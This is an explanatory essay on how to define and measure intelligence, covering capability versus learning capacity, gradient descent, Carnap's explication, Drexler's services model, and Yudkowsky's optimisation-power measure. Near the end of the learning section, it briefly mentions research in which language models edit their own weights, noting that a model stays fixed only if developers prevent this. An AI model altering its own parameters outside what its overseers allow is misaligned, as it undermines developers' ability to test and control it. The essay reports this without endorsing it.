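# Defining Intelligence as Emergent Capabilities, and Whether Proxies Can Measure Them

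## Capabilities, learning capacity and optimisation

Intelligence has no agreed definition. Psychologists, biologists and computer scientists have used the word for skill at solving problems, adaptation to an environment, quick learning, and whatever an IQ test measures. Many define intelligence either as the abilities a system has once a process such as evolution or training has shaped it, or as the capacity to learn abilities it still lacks. The difference matters in artificial intelligence (AI), where developers, regulators and forecasters want to compare systems with one another and with people. They nearly always do so using numbers, such as a test score, an error rate or the length of a task that a system can finish. These numbers are easier to obtain than what people want to know, and can fail to reflect it accurately.

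### Two students

Ruth can already solve integrals, the calculus problems of finding the area under a curve. Ivan has never seen one, but an hour after a tutor explains the method, he can solve them too. People disagree about which of them is more intelligent. They can more easily agree that Ruth started with the capability and Ivan had the capacity to learn it.

A *capability* is something a system, such as a student, an animal or a computer program, can do to a stated standard under stated conditions. "Ruth can solve integrals" is vague because it gives neither a standard nor conditions, but a teacher can check whether Ruth gets nine out of ten textbook integrals right in an hour without a calculator. A single answer, right or wrong, would not settle that claim. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly defines an AI model's capability as a stable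 pattern of performance over groups of test items that share similar conditions. A model may fail a single item because of randomness in how it generates its answer, an ambiguous question, or marking software that misreads the reply.

Stability is not quite enough, though. If Ruth had memorised the answers to every problem in her textbook, her results on those problems would be stable, but she might fail a new one. The conditions therefore have to include problems she has not seen before.

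Ivan has no capability with integrals at the start of his hour, but he does have *learning capacity*, which is how well and how efficiently a system gains new capabilities. The resources it uses may be hours, worked examples or, for a machine, computation. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity", which *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) cites as an early version of the idea. We can tell almost nothing about Ruth's learning capacity from her exam results, because she may have picked up integration in an afternoon or struggled with it for two years.

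Learning capacity is also hard to measure, because nobody learns at a constant rate. Chen imagines one student who learns quickly but slows down after mastering 90 per cent of the material, and another who starts slowly but is faster from that point on. Which one learns better depends on how much of the material the teacher expects them to master. A measure of learning capacity therefore needs a stated standard, as a measure of capability does.

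### How gradient descent works

Training gives an AI system its capabilities, and natural selection shaped the brains with which Ruth and Ivan learn. Both are *optimisation processes*, which move a system, or the world, towards states ranked higher by some criterion. The essay *The ground of optimization* describes an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target states, and that keeps doing so despite disturbances. Its simplest example is a computer finding the square root of two.

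The program starts with the guess x = 1 and measures the error of a guess as (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² equals 2 and grows as x² moves away from 2. The slope of the error at any x is 4x(x² − 2), which is −4 at x = 1. A negative slope means the error falls as x rises, so the program raises x by the size of the slope times a small step size of 0.001, which makes the next guess 1.004. The slope there is about −3.98, so the guess after that is about 1.008. After more than a thousand such steps, the slope is almost flat and the guess has settled at 1.41421. This procedure is called *gradient descent*, "gradient" being the mathematical word for slope.

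Someone can overwrite the guess while the program is running, and the later steps will correct it. The essay treats every number the computer can store as a safe starting point, but some fail. A guess of −1 leads to minus the square root of two, a guess of exactly zero stays at zero because the slope there is flat, and with this step size a guess of 30 moves further from the answer at every step. The general idea still holds if it is limited to a basin, the set of starting points from which an optimising system reaches its target.

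A neural network trains in the same way, with far more numbers. The network is a large formula with adjustable values called *parameters*, and a large language model (the kind of network behind chatbots) has billions of them. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then computes the *training loss*, the error that training reduces, which for language models is mainly the error in predicting the next token. If the network gave the true next token a probability of 0.10, the loss on that token is −ln 0.10, or about 2.30. The program then calculates the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The new parameters are θ − η∇L, where θ is the old parameters, ∇L the slopes of the loss and η the step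 size. Given the same text again, the network might assign the true token a probability of 0.12, for a loss of about 2.12. The program usually averages the slopes over a batch of texts before each step, and it repeats the cycle many times. A system's *scale* is the amount of computation and data used to train it, together with its number of parameters.

### How natural selection compares

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, describes both natural selection and the training of neural networks with one formula, Δθ = Mf + b + ξ. Here Δθ is the change in a set of values, which may be a network's parameters or the average traits of a population. The term f is the slope of performance with respect to those values, M rescales the movement in each direction, b covers extra pushes such as momentum, and ξ is random noise.

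An invented example shows how Mf, the main term in the formula, works. Suppose half the birds in a population have bills 1 centimetre long, half have bills 3 centimetres long, and chicks inherit their parents' bill length. Long-billed birds leave 1.2 times as many offspring as the average bird, and short-billed birds leave 0.8 times as many. In the next generation, 60 per cent of the birds have long bills, and the mean length has risen from 2 to 2.2 centimetres. The formula gives the same result. Fitness rises by 0.2 for each centimetre of bill (the slope), the variance in bill length is 1, and their product is a change of 0.2. If the bills instead measured 1.9 and 2.1 centimetres and the slope stayed the same, the variance would be only 0.01. Because selection can only act on existing variation, the mean would then rise by just 0.002 centimetres.

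Gradient descent and evolution differ in where the step size and slope come from. In gradient descent, an engineer chooses the step size and the program calculates the slope at a single set of parameters. In evolution, the existing spread of traits acts as the step size, and the slope exists only as differences in number of offspring across a whole population, without being calculated. Engineers also write down the loss before training starts, whereas nature has no formula for fitness, only organisms that leave more or fewer descendants. Frank points out that the difference between increasing fitness and reducing loss is only one of sign.

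The shared formula supports weaker conclusions than its generality might suggest. Frank presents it as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. It divides any change into parts, so it would hold whatever abilities evolution and training produced. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, prove a narrower but more substantial result about networks trained by random mutation, where the loss determines which mutations survive and no gradient is computed. In the limit of small mutations, this training is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added, and the noise disappears when averaged over many independent runs. Their simulations showed the match for mutations of ordinary size too, in both shallow and deep networks. Random variation and selection can therefore follow a gradient without calculating it. However,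 the proof concerns small changes to a network's parameters, and a living population is much more complicated because it reproduces sexually and its environment shifts.

### What the criterion leaves out

Neither criterion describes the abilities that result. The training loss depends on the probabilities a network gives to tokens, and has no term for arithmetic, translation or planning. Suppose the training text includes a worked integral. A network that can integrate will predict the last line better than one that cannot, so its loss will be lower. A network that has memorised the page will also have a lower loss, and the two cannot be told apart by their loss on that page.

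Evolution shows the same gap on a larger scale. Its criterion is leaving offspring, and its results include eyes, spider webs and the human brain. Ruth's skill at calculus is even further removed from that criterion. Calculus is only about 350 years old, far too recent for selection to have favoured people who are good at it, but selection had already produced the kind of brain that could learn it.

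Optimisation is also distinct from ability. By the definition in *The ground of optimization*, a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley and a growing tree are both optimising systems. A network that identifies faces is not an optimising system while it runs, even though an optimisation process produced it. The process and its product need separate descriptions, and a measure of one may not measure the other.

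### From a word to a number

Ruth's teacher wants to know whether she understands integration, so he gives her twenty problems. The problems and their marking scheme form a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Her mark is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the ability of interest. A model's training loss and scale can also serve as proxies, since they are easy to record, and lower loss and larger scale tend to accompany better performance.

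Integration is easy to measure because the answers are right or wrong. Planning and abstraction are harder. People describe planning in qualitative terms, such as looking several steps ahead, noticing that a scheme is failing, or giving up something now for something better later. No obvious unit covers all of these, so it is unclear whether a number can represent such abilities.

Temperature is an encouraging precedent. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap observed that scientific concepts often develop from a category ("warm") to a comparison ("warmer than") to a quantity ("25 degrees centigrade"), according to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him. He did not think every concept would go through all three stages. Chen quotes his remark that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity exactly, by describing a test, and then dropped it because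 they never found the laws they had hoped would link it to other things.

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes two views of intelligence. Realists hold that it is a single capacity measurable across all systems, while pluralists see many capacities, each tied to its context. A desert ant, for example, finds its way home by keeping track of distance and direction, which works well on featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest. A realist would say that the ant and a human hiker are solving the same problem by different means, while a pluralist would say that they have different problems and that ranking them makes no sense. Pluralism has a drawback, which Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If every strategy that succeeds in its niche counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes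 anything. Even a pluralist can measure how far an ant misses its nest, though, so the dispute matters most for single scores meant to cover every capacity.

### Carnap's four tests

Carnap called the replacement of a vague concept with a more exact one *explication*. In his view, an explication can be more or less satisfactory but not correct or incorrect, because the original concept is too vague to determine whether it is right. In 1950 he gave four tests for a satisfactory explication, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

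The new concept should be *similar* enough to the ordinary one to replace it in most cases. It should be *exact*, with clear rules of use, and *fruitful*, which for an empirical concept means that it appears in many general laws. It should also be as *simple* as the other three requirements allow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* illustrates the method with the International Astronomical Union's 2006 definition of "planet", which requires a body to orbit the Sun, be massive enough for gravity to pull it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. The definition kept eight familiar planets but excluded Pluto, so astronomers gave up a little similarity for much more exactness. Carnap's own example was the whale, which ordinary speech once counted as a fish but zoology does not.

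The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one does not solve the original problem, but only serves "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many such problems arise from the vagueness of everyday words. His reply works well for the question of whether whales are fish, but it is less satisfying for someone who wants to know whether a machine can plan and receives a score on a puzzle set. This is why a proxy's similarity to the everyday concept matters so much in judging it.

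Chen applies the four tests to six definitions of intelligence, looking for one that allows a fair comparison of humans and AI. IQ scores do poorly on similarity because they exclude infants, animals and anyone else who cannot take the test. "Solving complex problems" is simple but inexact, because what counts as complex depends on the solver. Maximising reward does poorly on fruitfulness because there is no common scale for comparing a person's rewards with a machine's. Adaptation to the environment is too broad, since it would include viruses and tardigrades. He thinks learning efficiency also fails on similarity, because children learn better than adults, yet few people would say that intelligence declines from childhood on. He prefers the sixth definition, the ability to predict, but adds to it the ability to benefit from one's predictions.

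These verdicts depend on judgement more than the method suggests. Carnap ranked simplicity below the other three tests, but that doesn't settle how much similarity to give up for exactness or fruitfulness, and he allowed "considerable differences" between the old concept and the new. A supporter of the learning definition could answer that children really are more intelligent in the sense that matters, and that this is a discovery, like finding that whales are not fish.

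Carnap faced a similar problem with the word "probability". He concluded that the rival definitions described two different concepts, the degree to which evidence supports a statement and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no broader concept could cover both. The same may be true of "intelligence" when the word is applied to both Ruth and Ivan.

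## Is intelligence what a system can do or how well it learns?

In the talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2018) argued that learning and competence (roughly, capability) are separate components of intelligence. People call a child intelligent because she learns fast, even if she is not yet good at anything. They call an expert intelligent because she solves hard problems, without asking how fast she learns new subjects. Drexler thinks people seldom notice that the word covers both because the two usually come together in humans.

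In a 2019 report of the same name, Drexler traced the confusion to the standard definitions of superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. In 1966 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence similarly in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Both definitions describe what an accomplished adult can do, and readers tend to assume that such a machine would also learn as an adult does, continuously and from its own experience.

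Drexler's main argument is that competence can exist without learning. If a drug stopped an expert from forming long-term memories, she could still solve problems brilliantly, and we would still call her intelligent. In a similar real case, a 1953 operation left Henry Molaison unable to form lasting memories of events, but he scored above average on an IQ test two years later. AI developers routinely separate competence from learning by training a model and then releasing a version whose parameters no longer change. A program that learned Go by *reinforcement learning*, in which training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, plays just as well when it faces a customer and receives no reward.

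Machines can also learn in ways that people cannot. A trainee surgeon learns from her own patients and passes on her skill by teaching. Developers can pool the experience of thousands of copies of a program, train a new version on all of it, and distribute that version as a download. Test scores are a poor guide to how well people learn, and a poorer one for models. Classmates have had similar lessons, but two models with the same score may have trained on very different amounts of text.

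Drexler cares about the distinction partly for safety reasons. Developers can thoroughly test a model that never changes after release. If competence always came with learning, testing a system would not establish how it would behave later.

Bostrom's book shows how much can depend on which meaning of intelligence an author has in mind. On one critical reading, it uses three conceptions of intelligence: the ability to do nearly every cognitive task that humans can do, a quantity on a single scale, and skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. The argument that a machine slightly better than humans would soon be vastly better starts from the first conception, since designing AI is a human cognitive task and a machine that beats us at all such tasks will beat us at designing AI. It then shifts to the second, because intelligence can grow in proportion to its current level only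 if it is a single quantity. If intelligence is a bundle of skills, an improvement in AI design need not raise the others. A defender can reply that several skills might improve one another and rise together, but that is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

### Competence without one general learner

Drexler's alternative to a single superintelligent machine is a large collection of AI services, each of which uses limited time and resources to perform a task for a client. His favourite example is translation. To translate a chemistry textbook well, a system needs to know chemistry, and to translate a novel well, it needs to know a great deal about human motives. Such a system might know more about the world than any person, yet it only translates text and need not learn anything while doing so.

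Existing services create new ones by gathering data, designing and training networks, and testing the results. The collection can therefore gain capabilities without any single service that both learns and acts in the world. Drexler equates general intelligence with the open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, so learning is still part of intelligence in his account, but it happens while services are being developed rather than in the finished services.

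An audience member at the talk asked whether a system that combined general learning with universal competence would be more useful than either alone. Drexler doubted that training a system on everything in the world was a coherent idea. He asked what single reward would cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of a tennis-playing robot, and why anyone would think of them as one task.

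Next-token prediction turned out to be a good answer for the first two. A network that predicts text about chemistry and text in Greek is doing one task, with one loss, and it learns some of both subjects. A month after Drexler's report, OpenAI published GPT-2, an early demonstration of how much a network could learn this way. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises the report for neglecting *foundation models*, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses, and for giving the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. Drexler has since acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. His expectation about how developers would make these products has held up less well than his distinction between learning and competence, which still applies because a released foundation model can be a fixed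 product.

### Training for each task or for new ones

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who doubted in 2020 that Drexler's approach would go as far as Drexler thought, made a different distinction. In his task-based approach, a system does well at many tasks because its developers have optimised it for each one. In his generalisation-based approach, a system can understand new tasks with little or no specific training by drawing on experience. He saw these as the ends of a spectrum, partly because people divide up tasks rather arbitrarily. For example, it is debatable whether a program that trained by playing against itself faces a new task when it plays against people, who have different styles.

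He compared the task-based end to electricity, a powerful and general technology that still required engineers to design the lamp, the motor and the refrigerator separately. His first example of the other end was GPT-2 and its successor GPT-3, which were trained to predict the next word and could then do many other language tasks. His second was humans. Evolution gave our ancestors fast learning, motor control and social skills, and childhood refines these and adds language. Almost none of this involves the work that adults now do, so an accountant, for example, reuses abilities that developed for other purposes.

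Ngo expected task-based training to work well wherever data was plentiful, and thought it might even automate most tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. He expected it to struggle with jobs like a chief executive's. A chief executive sets strategy, hires people and writes speeches, and each of these depends on the company, its rivals, and how both may change over decades. Nobody can simulate all that realistically enough to generate training data, and there are few chief executives to learn from, whereas reinforcement learning at the time often needed billions of steps to master much simpler tasks. He therefore expected AI to become able to do such jobs by learning general skills on data-rich tasks and transferring them.

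Some of this has held up well. Developers built the leading general-purpose systems on models that learned from broad text, and companies that trained specifically on driving produced the driverless taxis in several American cities, as Ngo predicted. But his other suggestion for teaching general skills, an agent that follows instructions in a simulated world, has mattered less than text. Companies also mostly no longer choose between training for specific tasks and training for general skills, because they now use both on the same model. In November 2025, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that he had heard every AI company had teams producing new reinforcement learning environments to add to the training mix. Ngo's prediction about chief executives is harder to check because there is no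 agreed standard for doing that job well.

Sutskever thought that all this task training hid a weakness. He described two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career, and Sutskever compared current models to the first. He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". As informal evidence, he mentioned a coding assistant that fixes one bug by introducing another, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. This example concerns the models of 2025 and doesn't measure the size of the gap, but the comparison between the students shows why a competition result alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

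### Understanding, and what updates it

In *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence*, Robert Kralisch uses "intelligence" for only one part of the mind. He describes thinking as translating observations into actions, which can happen at several levels.

At level 1, an observation leads straight to an action, as in a lookup table. Ruth is at this level when she remembers that the integral of 2x is x² plus a constant. At level 2, a model or algorithm computes the response, perhaps with the help of memories, as when she works out an unfamiliar integral by methods she already knows. If she then memorises the result, level 2 has added to level 1. Level 3 improves the models themselves, mainly by reducing prediction errors. Ivan relies on it during his hour with the tutor. Kralisch calls level 2 understanding and level 3 intelligence. He also mentions a level 4, learning how to learn, which improves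 level 3.

On this view, intelligence contributes to performance only indirectly. If an agent's models already fit its surroundings perfectly and nothing unexpected ever happened, the agent would have no use for level 3, and an observer could not tell how much of it the agent had. A test made up entirely of familiar tasks would therefore provide no evidence about intelligence.

One commenter on the essay objected that people use "intelligence" for any mental ability, and most often for solving problems. If a hunter-gatherer wants fruit from a thorny tree he cannot climb, and works out that he can knock the fruit down with a branch from another tree, most people would call that intelligent. Kralisch replied that this might involve only level 2, since someone who already understands branches and loose objects can combine those ideas without changing them. The reply is consistent, but his definition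 then excludes one of the clearest everyday examples of intelligence. He conceded he should perhaps avoid the word until he found a better one.

Kralisch also suggests that some readers may prefer the terms *crystallised* and *fluid* intelligence for levels 2 and 3. Psychologists use "crystallised" for accumulated knowledge and skill, and "fluid" for reasoning through unfamiliar problems. The terms don't match the levels exactly, because the man under the fruit tree is using fluid intelligence even if he learns nothing.

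AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's best players, illustrates the difference. One of its networks suggested promising moves without searching ahead, which is a crystallised skill. A search procedure then explored how the game might continue after each one and usually found a better move, which is closer to fluid reasoning. Neither process changed the network during a game. The network learned afterwards, when the developers trained it on games the program had played against itself, so that it could immediately suggest moves that had previously taken a search to find. Reasoning and learning are thus separate processes, but each can improve the other.

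A second commenter proposed that intelligence is the ability to form accurate beliefs from experience. A weak-willed person may understand the world very well but achieve little, and a system could conceivably observe the world without having any goals. Kralisch agreed that this definition matched his level 3. The same commenter also wanted to separate intelligence from generality. AlphaGo excels at one task, while a mouse copes with thousands of situations without excelling at any, so ranking them on a single scale would hide what is interesting about both.

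### Legs and money

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Kralisch objects that this describes general competence. A woman who loses her legs can achieve fewer goals in most environments, but her thinking has not changed, so it would be strange to call her less intelligent. He responds similarly to the claim that companies are already superintelligent. A company can do more than any one person, but it also acts on the world through very different means, which may explain much of its advantage. Another of his essays, *Extended Embodiment*, describes a superintelligent stone that can talk but cannot move. It can change almost nothing while it is alone on a beach, but it can do more once somebody picks it up.

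Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, reach the opposite conclusion. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that this disposition belongs to an agent together with its surroundings. They compare this to an electrical circuit. A battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb together but not alone, so the disposition to light it belongs to the whole circuit. Likewise, a person's success depends on language, tools and other people. By this reasoning, the woman who lost her legs is part of a system that has become less intelligent at some tasks. Barack and Jaegle accept that nobody could then rank agents on a single scale of intelligence.

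The circuit analogy is not quite decisive, because a battery has a voltage of its own, and an engineer can compare two batteries by putting each into the same circuit. Someone who thinks of intelligence as the agent's own contribution can likewise compare agents by keeping the body, tools and surroundings fixed and changing only the agent. Barack and Jaegle's argument is more convincing where no fair common setting exists, as with the desert ant and the hiker.

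Money raises a similar problem. *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* points out that a billion dollars would greatly increase someone's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments without making them any cleverer. A commenter replied that wealth is a fact about the state of the world, whereas Legg and Hutter's formal measure tests only what an agent brings to every environment. The essay's author answered that Legg and Hutter's informal definition does not mention this assumption. A billion dollars would have helped almost anyone with almost any goal between 1900 and 2020, which is surely a wide range of environments. Knowing when American presidents were born helps with very little, yet it counts as part of intelligence. Charisma and physical strength are even harder to exclude than money, because they belong to the person as much as knowledge does.

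The author suggests that intelligence helps an agent both choose good plans and carry them out, while wealth mainly helps with the second. This is partly right, but a billionaire can also hire people to choose her plans. In practice, requiring that a capability be stated with its conditions serves much of the same purpose as this distinction. A tester who specifies whether a model may use a web browser and how much computing time it has can at least compare two models on equal terms.

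### The frozen expert and the blank learner

Suppose a company has 100 kinds of work. A frozen model, which cannot change, does all of them to a professional standard. A second system can do none of them yet, but can learn any one in two days. If the work never changes, the second system needs 200 days to match the frozen model and never surpasses it.

Now suppose that every ten days the company drops one of the original tasks and adds a new one that the frozen model cannot do. After 200 days, the model can do 80 of the current 100 tasks. By then the learner has mastered 100 tasks, at most 20 of which are obsolete, so it can do at least 80 of the current ones. It keeps improving while the model falls further behind. Anyone who measured them in the first month would have ranked the model higher.

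To count as capable, the frozen model has to handle contracts and patients it has never seen, which an encyclopaedia cannot do. A supporter of the learning definition would therefore go too far in saying that the model is no more intelligent than an encyclopaedia and that the credit belongs to whatever process filled it. Doing "every listed task" may also require learning. If the list includes repairing an unfamiliar machine with the help of its manual, the model must be able to learn something from the manual. Good's definition covers all intellectual activities, including learning, so a machine that fully met it could not be purely a frozen expert.

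The idea of a completely blank learner is just as hard to maintain, because a learner needs some built-in preference among patterns before it can learn anything from examples. Shown the numbers 1, 2, 4, it might expect 8, because each number is double the last, or 7, because the gaps grow by one. A learner that knew nothing would have no reason to prefer either to any other number. Evolution gave Ivan his preferences, and years of school added to them before he met the tutor.

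Sutskever pictures superintelligence as a learner of this more realistic kind. He told Patel that he imagined producing "a superintelligent 15-year-old" that knows little but is eager to become a programmer or a doctor. He prefers this to a finished mind that can already do every job, partly because no human would meet that standard. Each person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and makes up for it by continuing to learn. But a 15-year-old already knows a language, understands how objects fall and can guess what other people want. Without these abilities, they would be a very slow medical student.

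Before it has learned anything, the blank learner also performs no better than a rock. Barack and Jaegle remark that a rock does not play tennis extremely badly, because it has no potential to play at all. The learner does have potential, but an observer can find it only by teaching the learner something and checking what it can do afterwards.

### When a frozen model learns

That check is also a test of a capability. "Can solve nine out of ten integrals after an hour with a tutor" states a standard and conditions, just as "can solve nine out of ten integrals" does. Drexler writes, "The ability to learn is a capability", and sees no need to treat it as different in kind from the others. Natural selection produced it in humans along with eyesight and balance, so the definition of intelligence as the abilities that an optimisation process has produced already includes learning.

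The remaining dispute is about how much weight learning should have. One argument for putting it first is that many other abilities come from it. François Chollet built his measure of intelligence around how efficiently a system gains skills, and Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell also distinguish intelligence from merely having many capabilities. But an employer who needs a contract translated by noon has little reason to value learning above existing skill. Learning is also unusual among capabilities because a test of it works only if the system starts without the skill in question. Once developers have trained a model on the task, the same test measures competence instead.

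Language models make this distinction even harder to draw because they can learn without any change to their parameters. Suppose a user invents a language in which the plural of "tam" is "tamm" and the plural of "rel" is "rell", and then asks for the plural of "sog". A capable model will answer "sogg", although the rule appeared nowhere in its training. The model computes each next token from text that includes the examples, so they change its answer in the same way that a different question would. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, and it became widely known through GPT-3 in 2020.

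Kralisch allows that a model can have some limited level 3 ability in this way, because changing the text in front of it can work as well as changing the model. Drexler's expert with the blocked memory could likewise follow a new explanation for several minutes and use it, so her injury would separate competence from lasting memory but not from all learning.

In-context learning therefore refutes the simple argument that a frozen model cannot be intelligent because it cannot learn. But the model still falls short of Ivan, who will still be able to integrate next week. It keeps the rule for plurals only while the examples remain in its text, and it can take in only a limited amount of text at once. A developer can save notes and supply them again later, but the model then needs those notes every time it applies the rule.

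In 2020, Ngo thought that even a superintelligent system would find it hard to improve its thinking by editing its own parameters, which he compared to making a person smarter through brain surgery. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes experiments in which a language model edits its own parameters, and others in which it repairs a damaged copy of itself. Unlike a helpful prompt, such an edit remains after the task ends. A model that can do this stays frozen only if its developers prevent such edits, and those who want the stability that Drexler valued will have to decide whether to allow them.

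## Optimisation power: how improbable an achieved outcome is

One way to avoid the dispute over competence and learning is to look only at results. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed that a system's *optimisation power* is greater the less likely its outcome would have been with nothing aiming for it. A driver who reaches the airport and a chess program that beats a strong player both achieve outcomes that random turns or moves would almost never produce.

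### Counting bits

The calculation starts from a *preference ordering*, which ranks outcomes from worse to better without saying by how much. It also needs a default probability for each outcome, meaning how likely that outcome would be if nothing were aiming for it. Adding up the default probabilities of the achieved outcome and of every other outcome ranked at least as high gives the chance of doing this well by accident. Optimisation power is minus the base-2 logarithm of that chance, in bits:

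OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and an agent achieves the second best. The chance of doing at least as well at random is 2/8, so the agent scores 2 bits. Each further bit halves that chance. If Ruth's twenty integrals had been multiple choice, with four options each, someone guessing at random would get full marks about once in 1.1 trillion attempts, so full marks would be worth 40 bits.

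Yudkowsky's simplest version counts the possible outcomes instead of weighting them by probability. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several such measures, showed why the weights matter. If the list includes a huge number of outcomes that break the laws of physics, all ranked below what normally happens, then a stone lying on the ground gets a high score because its outcome counts as very rare. Giving those impossible outcomes a probability of zero reduces the stone's score to zero.

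The measure also has to limit which preferences an observer can attribute to an agent, because anyone can invent preferences after seeing the outcome. Any sequence of thirty coin tosses would count as 30 bits of optimisation for an agent who wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky's safeguard is that assuming an agent with a goal should shorten the description of what happens, including what the observer has not yet seen. A preference for that exact sequence explains nothing, because stating the preference takes at least as long as stating the sequence itself.

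Because the scale is logarithmic, the bits for independent achievements add up. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, so solving a well-scrambled one is worth 65 bits. A robot that solves ten scores 650 bits, even though it is no better at solving cubes than it was after the first. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay therefore suggested averaging over what a system can be expected to achieve in a single run. An action with an uncertain result can also be scored by averaging the bits for its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the action makes each one.

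### From optimisation to intelligence

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as raw optimisation power. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's job. A person who watches both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, optimised only chess positions. Quantifying breadth requires averaging over many environments, as Legg and Hutter's formal measure does.

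The definition includes the word "efficient" mainly because of natural selection, which works across domains (it produced both the bee and the beaver) but needed billions of years and an enormous number of trials. To account for efficiency, Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used.

The economist Robin Hanson asked what separates optimisation power from wealth and power. Another reader imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now steer the world more effectively than Einstein, but nobody would call him cleverer. Measuring efficiency, or how much he achieves with the resources he uses, solves this problem only if the money counts as one of those resources. If the password counts as knowledge instead, he still seems highly efficient, because he has achieved a great deal with a few keystrokes.

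Hanson also thought dividing by resources made little sense. He preferred a production function, which describes how a system's output on a task varies with each of its inputs. Yudkowsky replied in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) that economists compare unlike inputs by their market prices, and so rely on the judgement of whoever sets the prices, which doesn't help in measuring the intelligence of the whole economy. But he conceded that his own division was "handwaving" and could go wrong. For example, it gives the same score to a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion.

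Both minds get the same number of bits per operation, but they are far from equal. If each guess takes one operation, blind guessing finds a 40-bit outcome after about 1.1 trillion operations, so the first mind may just be guessing. Guessing an 80-bit outcome would take about 10²⁴ operations. Yudkowsky thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind outranks another if it does better with the same resources, but many pairs cannot be ranked.

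A participant in a 2012 discussion, *How to measure optimisation power*, argued that no correction was necessary because the resources used for computing already affect the result, since an AI that spends all its time calculating achieves little. This is true when time is short, but with a generous deadline, a system that wastes computation can reach the same outcome as an efficient one and get the same score.

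### When the gamble beats the sure thing

A preference ordering leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. A *utility function* adds this information by giving each outcome a number. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability given that action.

Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, and each has a default probability of one third. Every outcome is at least as good as the worst, so the worst scores 0 bits. The middle one scores −log₂(2/3), or 0.58 bits, and the best scores −log₂(1/3), or 1.58 bits. An action that guarantees the middle outcome scores 0.58. An even gamble between the worst and the best scores half of 1.58, or 0.79. Leaving the default unchanged scores the average of all three, or 0.72.

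The expected utilities are 3 for the sure thing, 2 for the gamble and 2.33 for the default of doing nothing. Yudkowsky's measure ranks them in reverse, giving the gamble the highest score and the sure thing the lowest. Doing nothing also scores well above zero, and its average score approaches 1.44 bits as the number of equally likely outcomes grows.

The AI researchers Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel hoped to find a version of the measure that used utilities. They wanted to follow the example of Claude Shannon, who in 1948 made information a quantity measured in bits. But a utility function's scale and zero point are arbitrary. Doubling every utility, or adding 100 to each, changes none of the agent's choices, so it should not change the score either. Alex Altair's proposal, roughly the gain in expected utility divided by its starting value, fails this test. In the example,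 the sure thing raises expected utility by 0.67 from 2.33, a gain of 29 per cent, but adding 100 to every utility reduces the gain to less than 1 per cent.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring utilities from the worst possible outcome and asking what share of the default's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. In the example, the best outcome supplies 4/7 of it, which makes it worth 0.81 bits. Now add an outcome with a utility of −1,000 that can never happen. The best outcome jumps to 1.58 bits, although nothing real has changed. (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel write that such an outcome can push the score as low as one likes. By their formula, it pushes the score up towards Yudkowsky's, so the utilities stop mattering.)

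John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) seems to offer a more natural source of bits. An efficient code gives short descriptions to likely things, just as Morse code uses a single dot for E, the most common letter in English. Wentworth imagines a code designed for a world in which good outcomes are likely. For someone who wants a house, this code gives "finished house" a short description and "pile of lumber" a long one, so building the house shortens the description of the world. He proves that for any utility function over a finite set of outcomes, there is a code for which maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising expected description length.

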